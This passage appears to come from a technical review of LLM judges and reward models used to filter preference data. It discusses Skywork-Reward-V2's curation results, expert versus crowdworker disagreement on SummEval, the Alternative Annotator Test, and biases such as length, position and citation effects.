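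Liu and colleagues tested this by asking people to judge random samples of the pairs that different filters would keep or would flip, meaning that the filter swaps the winner and the loser. These are the percentages of decisions that people agreed with:

| Reward model used as the filter | Kept pairs | Flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 69 | 57 |
| Older Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 72 | 61 |
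| Both older models | 71 | 60 |
| Stage 1 reward model | 78 | 79 |
| Gold reward model | 84 | 88 |
| Stage 1 and gold reward models | 86 | 92 |

Combining the two older models did not help, as one would expect if they make similar mistakes. The gold reward model did better than the Stage 1 model, which learned from the judges' labels, and the two together did best. This is good evidence that the human-verified data corrects some errors that the reward models would otherwise reinforce. But the 86% agreement with people applies only to pairs that both models checked. Agreement is 78% for pairs kept on the Stage 1 model's preference alone, so people would disagree with more than a fifth of them. Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, because people also disagree with one another.

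### How much the human labels added

Liu and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of the pipeline only in the first of eight rounds, because running all eight for every variant would have taken too long. They scored each reward model by its average accuracy on benchmarks that test whether it can pick the best of several responses. Filtering new pairs with LLM judges alone added 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human curation added 2.3 points over the starting model. In a version that also had human curation, putting similar human-verified examples in the judges' prompts added 0.9 points over plain LLM labels.

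A separate comparison varied how the annotators worked:

| Human annotation method | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 |
| With written attributes and guidelines | 72.1 |
| With search engines and LLM tools as well | 74.2 |

Each method used a different subset of pairs. Before the comparison, reward models trained on these subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided human annotation may not be real. The largest improvement, 2.1 points, came when annotators could use search engines and language models. Unaided people added little more than unaided judges did, so it would be misleading to conclude from the first set of results that people succeeded where models failed.

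There is one comparison over all eight rounds, which Liu and colleagues ran on an early version of the dataset. They removed the human guidance and filtered the same accumulated data with only the reward model and LLM judges:

| Round | Uncurated | Filtered without human guidance | Filtered with human guidance | With guidance and flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
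| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

By the eighth round, human guidance had added 4.8 points. This gain comes from both training on human-verified pairs and showing them to judges, so it doesn't measure the effect of the prompt examples alone.

Flipping added another 4 points when people had guided the process, but only 0.3 when they hadn't. This makes sense because reversing a label helps only if the filter was right to reject it. Flipping also fails for near-ties, where neither order is clearly correct. Liu and colleagues trained an experimental model on the 26 million curated pairs plus flipped pairs from the 14 million they had discarded. It averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 without the flipped pairs. They did not examine the flipped data thoroughly, and warn that it may contain noisy or unrepresentative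 preferences.

The poor results for unaided judges may also be out of date. The early rounds used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the last rounds added stronger ones, some with web search. When Liu and colleagues combined all the LLMs they used into a single judge, it averaged 86.0 on the same seven benchmarks, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the curated data. The combined judge did better than even the experimental model on questions with objectively correct answers, but worse on most tests of preference. Labels from today's judges might need less human guidance, particularly for mathematics and code.

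### Agreement with labels that models helped to make

Liu and colleagues also relabelled the gold set in four ways and measured how often each matched the original verified labels. They reported the results separately for objective pairs, where the labels are mostly uncontroversial, and subjective ones:

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
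| LLMs with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| LLMs with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |

LLMs guided by people matched the verified labels more often than people without LLM tools did. On subjective pairs, the difference was only one point, but it rose to eight when the LLMs were also given retrieved examples. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that combining people and models works better than using either alone.

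The table shows how well each method reproduces the protocol's labels, which is useful to a developer who already trusts that protocol. It is much weaker evidence about which method is most accurate, because the guided judges have two advantages over people working without tools. The people who made the verified labels could consult LLMs, and the retrieved examples come from the same gold set.

This effect could be large. Suppose the verified labels are 90% correct, and a person without tools is also 90% correct but makes mistakes independently. Both will be right on 81% of pairs and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. That is close to the 81% agreement that people without tools reached on objective pairs. A judge that repeated every mistake in the verified labels would agree with them 100% of the time without being any more accurate than the person. We don't know the true error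 rates here, but agreement alone can't show whether a judge is more accurate than people or repeats more of the labels' mistakes.

People tend to adopt a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers assign themes to quotes from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. In the main experiment, the majority labels from unassisted workers included 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested. When workers saw the suggestions, this share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. GPT-4's F1 score against the majority labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels had not changed. The suggestions did not make the workers faster.

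Using several models may not solve the problem, because they can share errors. In the same experiment, GPT-4's labels agreed more with Llama 3.1 70B's (an F1 of 0.62) than either model's labels did with those of unassisted people.

The influence was probably weaker in Skywork's case. Schroeder and colleagues used crowdworkers and a task with few clear answers, whereas Skywork's annotators had training and could check facts and code. About three quarters of the pairs in Stage 1 were objective. For those, a tool that finds a mistake improves the label, and copying its correct verdict does no harm. The concern is more serious for tone, level of detail and other matters of taste, where annotators have nothing to check a suggestion against. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their written guidelines reduce flexibility and may underrepresent minority preferences.

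### Tests outside the reward-model benchmarks

On the seven benchmarks, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the version of the seed dataset used here omits 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench, the oldest of the seven benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also removed pairs that shared long word sequences with prompts from any of the seven.

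The size of the dataset doesn't explain the whole gap either. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that reward models trained on its dataset of just over 40,000 human-annotated pairs scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to differences in style, and 73.7% on JudgeBench. Skywork's Qwen3 8B version scored 82.6% and 73.4% after training on 26 million pairs. When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer3, it scored only 70.4% and 62.7%. These scores depend heavily on the base model and the training method, so they can be used to rank datasets only when both stay the same.

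A bigger limitation is that these benchmarks test whether a reward model picks the better of some fixed responses, and a model that does this well won't necessarily train a good policy. Liu and colleagues argue that improvements on RewardBench above about 80% often don't carry over to other benchmarks. They also note that most benchmark labels are synthetic or automatic, so they compared several models with human judgements on a private test set. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people on 81.2% of pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 1.7-billion-parameter version agreed on 71.0%, although it had scored higher than GPT-4o on the public benchmarks (75.2 against 70.4). The human test therefore supports the larger model's lead, but suggests that the public benchmarks overstate how good the smaller one is.

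They also used the reward models for reinforcement learning. These are the resulting policies' averages on four tests of open-ended responses:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, older Skywork 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, older Skywork 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |
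| Official instruction-tuned model | 40.2 | 51.2 |

This is stronger evidence than the benchmarks, because it measures what a policy learned from the rewards. The improvement over the older reward models is large for Llama and smaller for Qwen, while the lead over the official models is only about one point. But as with RLTHF, language models grade the responses in these tests, and they may favour the same kinds of responses as the LLMs that labelled the training data. A blind human comparison of the trained policies would be better evidence.

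Independent tests found that some faults had survived the curation. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The leading model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, then preferred the wrong answer 31% of the time, compared with 24% for the Qwen3 8B version and 43% for the smallest Qwen version. All three share the same training pipeline, so the base model affects this weakness. The Llama version was more easily swayed than the Qwen3 8B version, even though it averaged 6.5 points higher on the seven benchmarks.

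## One judge compared with two groups of human annotators

Most studies of judges merge the human ratings of each example into one number before comparing it with the judge's rating, which hides any difference between groups of annotators. SummEval, a 2021 collection of machine-written news summaries, keeps expert and crowdworker ratings separate, and the two groups' ratings are almost unrelated. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) uses SummEval to measure how much a judge's apparent reliability depends on who rated the examples.

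### The same scores against experts and crowdworkers

SummEval has 1,600 summaries, because 16 systems each summarised the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 32B rate the same summaries and compared its scores with each group's average. These are the correlations:

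| | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would think the judge fairly good if they had only the expert ratings, but useless if they had only the crowd ratings.

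The crowdworkers' ratings predict one another at 0.61 to 0.63, which careless ratings would not do, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap. Narayanan estimates the reliability of the average coherence rating at 0.83 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts, where 1 means no noise, so correcting for noise would leave the gap almost unchanged. A weak judge doesn't explain the gap either, because the experts' average predicts the crowd's ratings just as badly as the judge does.

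Narayanan also tested smaller models from the same family. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.55 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size.

The experts and the crowd were evidently responding to different things. The system that wrote a summary accounts for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, as expected by chance. The crowd's ratings depended more on the article, which accounts for 11% to 16% of their variation, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Summary length explains almost none of the variation in the crowd's ratings. Those ratings would therefore not help a developer choose which of the 16 systems should write training summaries.

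Narayanan could not identify the cause. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts rated twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. The crowdworkers rated once and alone. A clerical error could also produce this pattern. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summary of the right article, the workers would still agree with one another and their ratings would still vary by article, but the ratings would be unrelated to the system, the length and the experts' ratings. There is no direct evidence that this happened. The result shows that the two groups can't replace each other, but not that the experts were right.

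### What the choice of panel does to selection

Suppose a developer keeps the 10% of summaries that the judge scores highest. The judge's scores have a correlation of 0.55 with the expert ratings and 0.04 with the crowd ratings. By the formula for gains from selection, this filter raises the average expert rating by 0.97 standard deviations but the average crowd rating by only 0.07.

A developer with only crowd ratings would reject this judge and look for one that matched the crowd. If one judge matched the experts perfectly and another matched the crowd perfectly, they would agree on only about 18 of the 160 summaries each selected, assuming normally distributed scores. Two random selections would share 16 on average. Developers using either judge could truthfully say they had validated it against people, but they would train on almost entirely different data depending on which judge they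 used.

Other groups may agree much more closely, as the judges and experts did when they ranked four collections of Korean questions and answers. But developers can rarely check whether they do. Of the 13 resources for testing judges that Narayanan examined, only SummEval met the requirements for the full item-by-item analysis. Narayanan also notes an earlier machine translation study in which professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems very differently.

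### Consistency is a separate question

A judge's agreement with itself can be low even when its agreement with people is respectable. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle any number of ratings:

| Judge | Does the summary contradict its source? | Which chatbot conversation is better? |
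|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

In the second task, Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. If a developer used it to label preference pairs, the labels for the other 39% would depend on which run the developer kept.

This problem can be partly fixed. In the first task, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Turning off random sampling makes a judge give the same verdict every time, but accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points below the single-run average. Haldar and Hockenmaier regard this as a drawback of consistency, although the differences are no larger than the normal variation between runs. They did not test proprietary models, which may be more consistent.

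Tiwari's local judges had the opposite problem. Their scores were consistent but disagreed with people's, so voting can't help. Besides Llama-3-8B, the study tested Qwen2.5-7B, which repeated its exact score for 92.3% of responses but had a correlation of only 0.340 with the annotators. Qwen's correlation with people was 0.68 on factual questions and 0.13 on writing, although these figures are rough because each category had only 60 responses.

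The two judges' scores correlated at 0.53, higher than either judge's correlation with human annotators. A developer who checks one judge against another could therefore mistake a shared error for confirmation.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

A developer can't determine from any of these statistics alone how much agreement is enough. People also disagree with one another, so the same correlation may be poor for one task and close to the best possible for another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether the judge represents a group of annotators as well as a member of that group does. The test needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 examples.

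The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether that person or the judge agrees more closely with the remaining annotators. Suppose A and B accept an example, C rejects it and the judge accepts it. With C left out, the judge agrees more closely because it matches A and B, while C matches neither. With A left out, the judge and A tie because both match B but not C. Ties count in favour of both sides. For numerical scores, the test compares distances instead of matches.

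Over all the examples, this gives the share on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Because a judge is cheaper, the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the person's share. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A t-test then checks whether the judge does better than this reduced share by more than chance would explain:

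t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d̄ is the person's share minus the judge's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across examples, and n is the number of examples. A strongly negative t favours the judge. Running one test per annotator increases the risk of a false win, so the method applies a correction that makes each win harder. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

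Take 100 examples that three annotators accept or reject. On 14 of them, all three people agree and the judge contradicts them. The judge also joins the other two against A on 16 examples, against B on 8 and against C on 2:

| Left out | Judge closer | Tie | Person closer | p-value, ε = 0.15 | p-value, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 70 | 14 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| B | 8 | 78 | 14 | 0.029 | 0.002 |
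| C | 2 | 84 | 14 | 0.218 | 0.020 |

After the correction, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.009, the next 0.018 and the largest 0.027. If the annotators are experts, with an allowance of 0.2, the judge beats all three and passes. If they are skilled annotators, it beats only A and fails, although without the correction it would also beat B and pass. If they are crowdworkers, it beats none of them. The labels are the same in all three cases, so a developer should choose the allowance before seeing the results.

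### Results over ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the six could not read images. With a plain prompt and no examples, the results were:

| Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
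| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Relation between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions, from images | 6 skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of tangram images | 50 crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
| Chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

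The models did best at labelling sentiment and worst at rating text written by other models, which is the task most like selecting training data. Putting four human-labelled examples in the prompt helped on SummEval, where two models then beat more than half of the experts on average. With some form of prompting, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench.

Newer models also fail often. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to datasets in which different people label different examples. It draws three human labels per example, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. The pass rate rose to 47% when each judge used the best of up to five prompting methods, but this figure is somewhat inflated because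 the best method was chosen using the same examples as the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method, but no model passed on persuasiveness.

One of the 20 datasets, which involves classifying small photographs, has independently known answers, so Omar and colleagues could compare the test's verdicts with real accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when the annotators are mostly right, as they were on 94% of these images.

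### What a pass leaves open

A pass shows only that the judge fits the group it was compared with. Different judges would probably pass against each of SummEval's two groups, and an expert compared with the crowdworkers might well fail. Neither version of the test can detect an error that the judge shares with the annotators. A group whose members often disagree can also be too easy to match. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

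Passing the test also doesn't show that the judge's errors are harmless in selection, because the test, like kappa, treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike. In the worked example, the judge passed against experts, but the 14 examples on which it contradicted a unanimous panel could all be clearly faulty examples that a filter would keep.

The test's score for comparing judges has a related weakness. The score is the average share of examples on which a judge is at least as close to the group as the person left out. On SummEval, Mistral 7B had the highest score (0.62) but the lowest correlation with the experts (0.12), while GPT-4o had a score of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to some ratings being much more common than others. A judge that nearly always gives the most common rating will often be close to the group, but a developer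 can't use its ratings to decide which examples to keep.

### Expert fields and contested questions

Results for a whole field can hide large differences between the skills involved. On skin lesions, all the models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed the test for colour features, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On support for queer youth, every model passed the test for sensitivity, but none passed for four of the other nine criteria. Many of the criteria the models struggled with required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A developer who filters medical or counselling data by one overall score could therefore be relying on the judge for the criteria it handles worst.

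Experts also disagree with one another, which makes a judge's agreement with them hard to interpret. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to classify how chatbots respond when users challenge their answers. The kappa between Llama and an expert was 0.67 on 320 responses, compared with 0.58 between two experts on 100 of them. On the hardest category, whether the chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, the kappa was 0.52 between Llama and the expert and 0.54 between the two experts.

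The judge was usable for deciding whether to keep or drop a claim, but not for choosing among the four options. The similar kappas concealed this by making the judge look as good as a second expert. When both experts agreed on the category, the judge gave the same answer only 44.9% of the time. That is surprisingly low, since the judge had matched the first expert on 71% of the full sample and experts usually agree on the easier cases. When Alnasser and colleagues merged the four options into keeping or dropping the claim, the figure rose to 85.2%.

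On some questions, people disagree because their values or experiences differ. Omar and colleagues examined ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe, using a dataset that divides its annotators into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed against all the annotators together, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in every group. The other three all failed with Latinx annotators, which a test against the whole pool alone would not have revealed. These failures don't prove that the models misjudge what Latinx annotators consider unsafe, because a model can also fail when a group's ratings are too few or too varied to support a pass.

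### A judge prompt that fitted only its tuning sample

Developers often improve a judge by rewriting its prompt until its scores match human labels. They then need new labels to test it, because the prompt may have come to fit the quirks of the old ones. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, used judges to rate how faithfully generated sentences reflected the data behind them. They labelled 540 sentences themselves, repeatedly adjusted the prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, and tested the result on 108 others. These are the weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones:

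| Judge | Tuning sample | New sample |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high reasoning effort) | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Kochelka and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's fall to overfitting. A sample of 108 is small, but the other judges' results hardly changed on the same sentences, so the new sample was not simply harder. The prompt had become tailored to one judge's behaviour on one set of examples, but the other judges' stable results show that it was not a bad prompt.

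The error would have changed the study's conclusion. Kochelka and colleagues included deliberately false facts in some of the data to test whether models reproduced them less faithfully than true ones. Kimi scored sentences based on false facts 0.05 points lower than those based on true facts, and DeepSeek scored them 0.18 points lower. If used to filter training data, DeepSeek would have discarded more of the examples that teach a model to follow a source that contradicts what it has learned.

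Kimi was not neutral either. On the human-labelled sentences, it scored 0.35 points higher than the annotators when the facts were true and 0.16 points higher when the facts were false. That 0.19-point gap is larger than the effect Kimi was used to measure, so a stable kappa of 0.71 did not rule out a bias in how it scored true facts relative to false ones.

### Choosing which examples people label

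All of these checks need human labels, which are expensive in expert fields. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) aims to get a better estimate of a judge's agreement with people from the same number of labels. The judge and several other models first score every example, and the method calculates how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the others'. It then draws 20 random subsets of the size researchers can afford to label and keeps the one whose correlation is closest to the full set's. For example, if the correlation is 0.70 on the full set and 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83 on three subsets, people label the second subset. The judge's correlation with those labels is the estimate.

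The method assumes that if a subset is typical of how models agree with one another, it is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. Unell and colleagues tested this with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, using 5 to 50 labels at a time. The average error was 18.7% lower than with random subsets, and the method needed about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy. For one set of medical texts, 25 labels chosen this way gave as good an estimate as 50 random ones. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, using 25 fewer labels saves $1,041.67.

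These are averages over 40 repetitions, and a developer normally runs the procedure once. In a single run, Metric Match came closer than a random subset only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 labels it did so no more than half the time. Estimates from small samples also remain imprecise. If a judge's true correlation with people is 0.55, an estimate from 25 random examples will typically fall between 0.2 and 0.8, and reducing the error by a fifth doesn't narrow that range much. The method costs little because the extra scores come from models, but it doesn't address which annotators to use. On SummEval, it would help a developer estimate a correlation of 0.55 if experts supplied the labels, or 0.04 if crowdworkers did.

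## Biases toward length, order, authority and other surface features

A judge can agree with annotators on most examples and still change its verdict when a citation, a heading or a few more sentences are added to a bad answer. Ordinary agreement tests can miss this because a judge that relies on length and tidiness will do well if the better answers in the sample also tend to be longer and tidier.

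Researchers test for these biases by changing a feature that should not matter, keeping the content fixed and counting the verdicts that change. The test of FineWeb-Edu's filter with Wikipedia-style text worked this way. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the method to twelve features in the JudgeBiasBench benchmark. They count reward models as judges.

### How JudgeBiasBench measures a bias

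Zhou and colleagues started with pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. For seven features, including length and formatting, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to add the feature to the worse response and weaken or remove it in the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reassessed the edited pairs, and they dropped those in which its choice no longer matched the human one. The other tests mostly left the responses unchanged and either switched their order or added a note, such as a claim that most people prefer the worse response.

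Their measure is

bias sensitivity rate = (verdicts right before the change and wrong after it) / (verdicts right before the change)

If a judge picks the better response in 80 of 100 pairs, and 12 of those 80 verdicts become wrong after the change, the rate is 15%. Leaving out the 20 pairs the judge already got wrong helps separate bias from lack of knowledge.

But a judge that reversed some verdicts at random after any rewording would also have a positive rate, so it helps to count the verdicts that go from wrong to right too. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts became wrong and only 118 became right, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the counts were 384 and 291, and accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.8%, so much of its 10% rate could come from random reversals.

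### Results for judges and reward models

The benchmark covers many kinds of request, but Zhou and colleagues illustrate each bias with the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. The table gives their illustrations for eight of the tests, with the bias sensitivity rates in per cent of two judges and two reward models on the full tests:

| Feature | Illustration | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Skywork-Reward-V2 | RM-RB2 |
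|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Pads the wrong answer with talk of careful examination | 11.2 | 30.5 | 15.5 | 38.2 |
| Formatting | Gives the wrong answer a heading and bold type | 22.1 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 35.2 |
| Authority | Has the wrong answer cite an invented book | 3.1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Confidence | Starts the wrong answer with "Undoubtedly" | 5.9 | 10.3 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| Agreement with the user | Has the user say first that 0.11 is larger | 8.1 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 19.8 |
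| Majority opinion | Adds a note that 90% of people prefer the wrong answer | 19.5 | 8.8 | – | – |
| Position | Puts the wrong answer first | 9.6 | 9.1 | – | – |
| Race | Starts the right answer with the writer's race | 12.7 | 25.5 | 21.1 | 39.3 |
| All applicable tests | | 10.2 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 23.3 |

A reward model scores each response without seeing the other one, so the tests of position and majority opinion don't apply to it.

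Both reward models in the table build on Llama 3.1 8B. On the unaltered pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2 was 83.0% accurate and RM-RB2 was 83.1% accurate. But RM-RB2's bias sensitivity rate was twice as high, and its accuracy fell to 68.9% on the altered pairs, compared with 81.5% for Skywork-Reward-V2. A developer who tested both models only on unaltered pairs would have missed this difference.

Small models fine-tuned for judging did worst, with overall rates of up to 42.4%. The large general-purpose models had rates of 10% to 12%, though size may explain part of the gap.

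Most of these judges are now old, but newer ones have weaknesses too. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on pairs in which the wrong answer had an appealing feature. It chose the right answer in 98% of pairs when the feature was formatting, 99% when it was confident wording, and 79% when it was a fabricated citation. The tests of confidence and citations drew on the same collection of factual questions, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the lower score on citations. Gemma 4 26B chose the right answer in only 51% of the citation pairs.

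In JudgeBiasBench, by contrast, authority was among the weakest biases. Yin and colleagues' cues may have been stronger because they also added institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers. A low bias rate on one benchmark doesn't show that a judge will ignore every version of the same feature.

### Order and close pairs

Studies differ on whether position bias is still a problem. Soumik (2026) found almost no position bias in five models, in a test where the two responses were identical and the judge could call a tie. (This study is also called *Judging the Judges* but is separate from the 2024 one on kappa.)

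*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead made four judges choose between two similar summaries of a news article, shown in both orders. In 24% to 53% of pairs, the judges picked the same position both times, and so chose a different summary each time. The two results are compatible, because a judge that can recognise a tie may still choose by position when it has to pick one.

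The direction of the bias also depended on where the article appeared in the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orderings for 52% of pairs. With the article last, it picked whichever came second in both orderings for 26%. Developers therefore need to measure position bias with the exact prompt they will use to label the data.

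Judges also differ in how much order affects them. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries, and in 794 of them it chose the summary in second position both times. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on 142 pairs. JudgeBiasBench would miss a bias like Claude Haiku's because it only tests for a preference for the first position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering are almost immune to position bias, but it tested them on multiple-choice and document questions. Zarei and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b as a judge, which also reasons before answering, and it still contradicted itself on about a quarter of pairs.

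In preference data, position bias does the most harm when the order isn't random. If one model's responses always come second, a judge that favours the second position will mark them as better throughout the data set.

### Skewed examples in the judge's prompt

Developers often put a few graded examples in the judge's prompt. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested how the verdicts in those examples affect the judge's own. Llama 3.1 8B accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. Ahmad and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed only the four examples in the prompt. Two annotators labelled the same 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another model settled their disagreements:

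| Verdicts in the prompt | Accepted, NExT-QA | Wrongly accepted, NExT-QA | Wrongly rejected, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 64.0% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 61.5% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (other examples) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 66.0% |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | – | – | 63.5% |

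The skew toward acceptance raised the acceptance rate 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one dataset and 19.5 points on the other. An equal skew toward rejection did not lower the acceptance rate.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased toward acceptance, so examples of accepted answers add to the bias while examples of rejected answers only offset it. But with balanced prompts, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did, which fits poorly with this explanation. The evidence also comes from one small judge and a single set of examples skewed toward acceptance, which had a different mix of question types from the other sets. The results are a good reason to balance the examples in a prompt, but other judges may react much less to skewed examples.

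Such leniency can make a filter with a fixed threshold nearly useless. People rejected 87 of the 200 NExT-QA answers. With balanced examples, 30% to 36% of the answers the judge kept were bad. With skewed examples, the judge kept 172 answers and 38% of them were bad, only slightly less than the 43.5% with no filter.

A judge's leniency matters less when a developer keeps a fixed share of the data than when the developer keeps every example above a threshold. Suppose four examples score 2.6, 3.2, 3.7 and 4.3, and the threshold is 3.5, so two pass. If a lenient prompt adds 0.5 to every score, three pass, but the top half still contains the same two examples.

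This works only if leniency raises all scores by about the same amount. It fails if the prompt favours one kind of example, or if so many examples get full marks that the judge can no longer rank them. A judge that only accepts or rejects gives no ranking, though some developers can rank examples by the probability it assigns to acceptance.

### What judges reward in answers with citations

Experiments that add a feature to a response show that it can change a verdict, but not how much it matters in real data. Hou, Daumé and colleagues estimated this in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), using researchers' comparisons of 12,249 pairs of machine-written answers to scientific questions. Four open models judged the same pairs. A regression then estimated how each feature was related to an answer's chance of winning, holding the other measured features constant.

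When a response's cited sources were one standard deviation more diverse, people were 1.8 points more likely to prefer it, and the model judges were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. The judges differed more on the number of citations. When a response had one standard deviation more citations, people were 3.5 points less likely to prefer it, Llama 3.3 70B was 2.1 points less likely, and Skywork-Critic 70B was 12.8 points less likely. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B showed no clear effect. A developer who used Skywork-Critic to label preference pairs might therefore unintentionally teach a model to cite much less.

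These are correlations that some other property of the responses could explain, so Hou and colleagues also altered the reference lists in a smaller set of 169 pairs. Changing the publication years or scrambling the titles made all four judges choose a response less often, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. But random past years reduced this rate more than impossible future years did. The judges couldn't open the sources, so they may have reacted to how old the references looked rather than to whether they were correct.

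### Bias in a judge's activations

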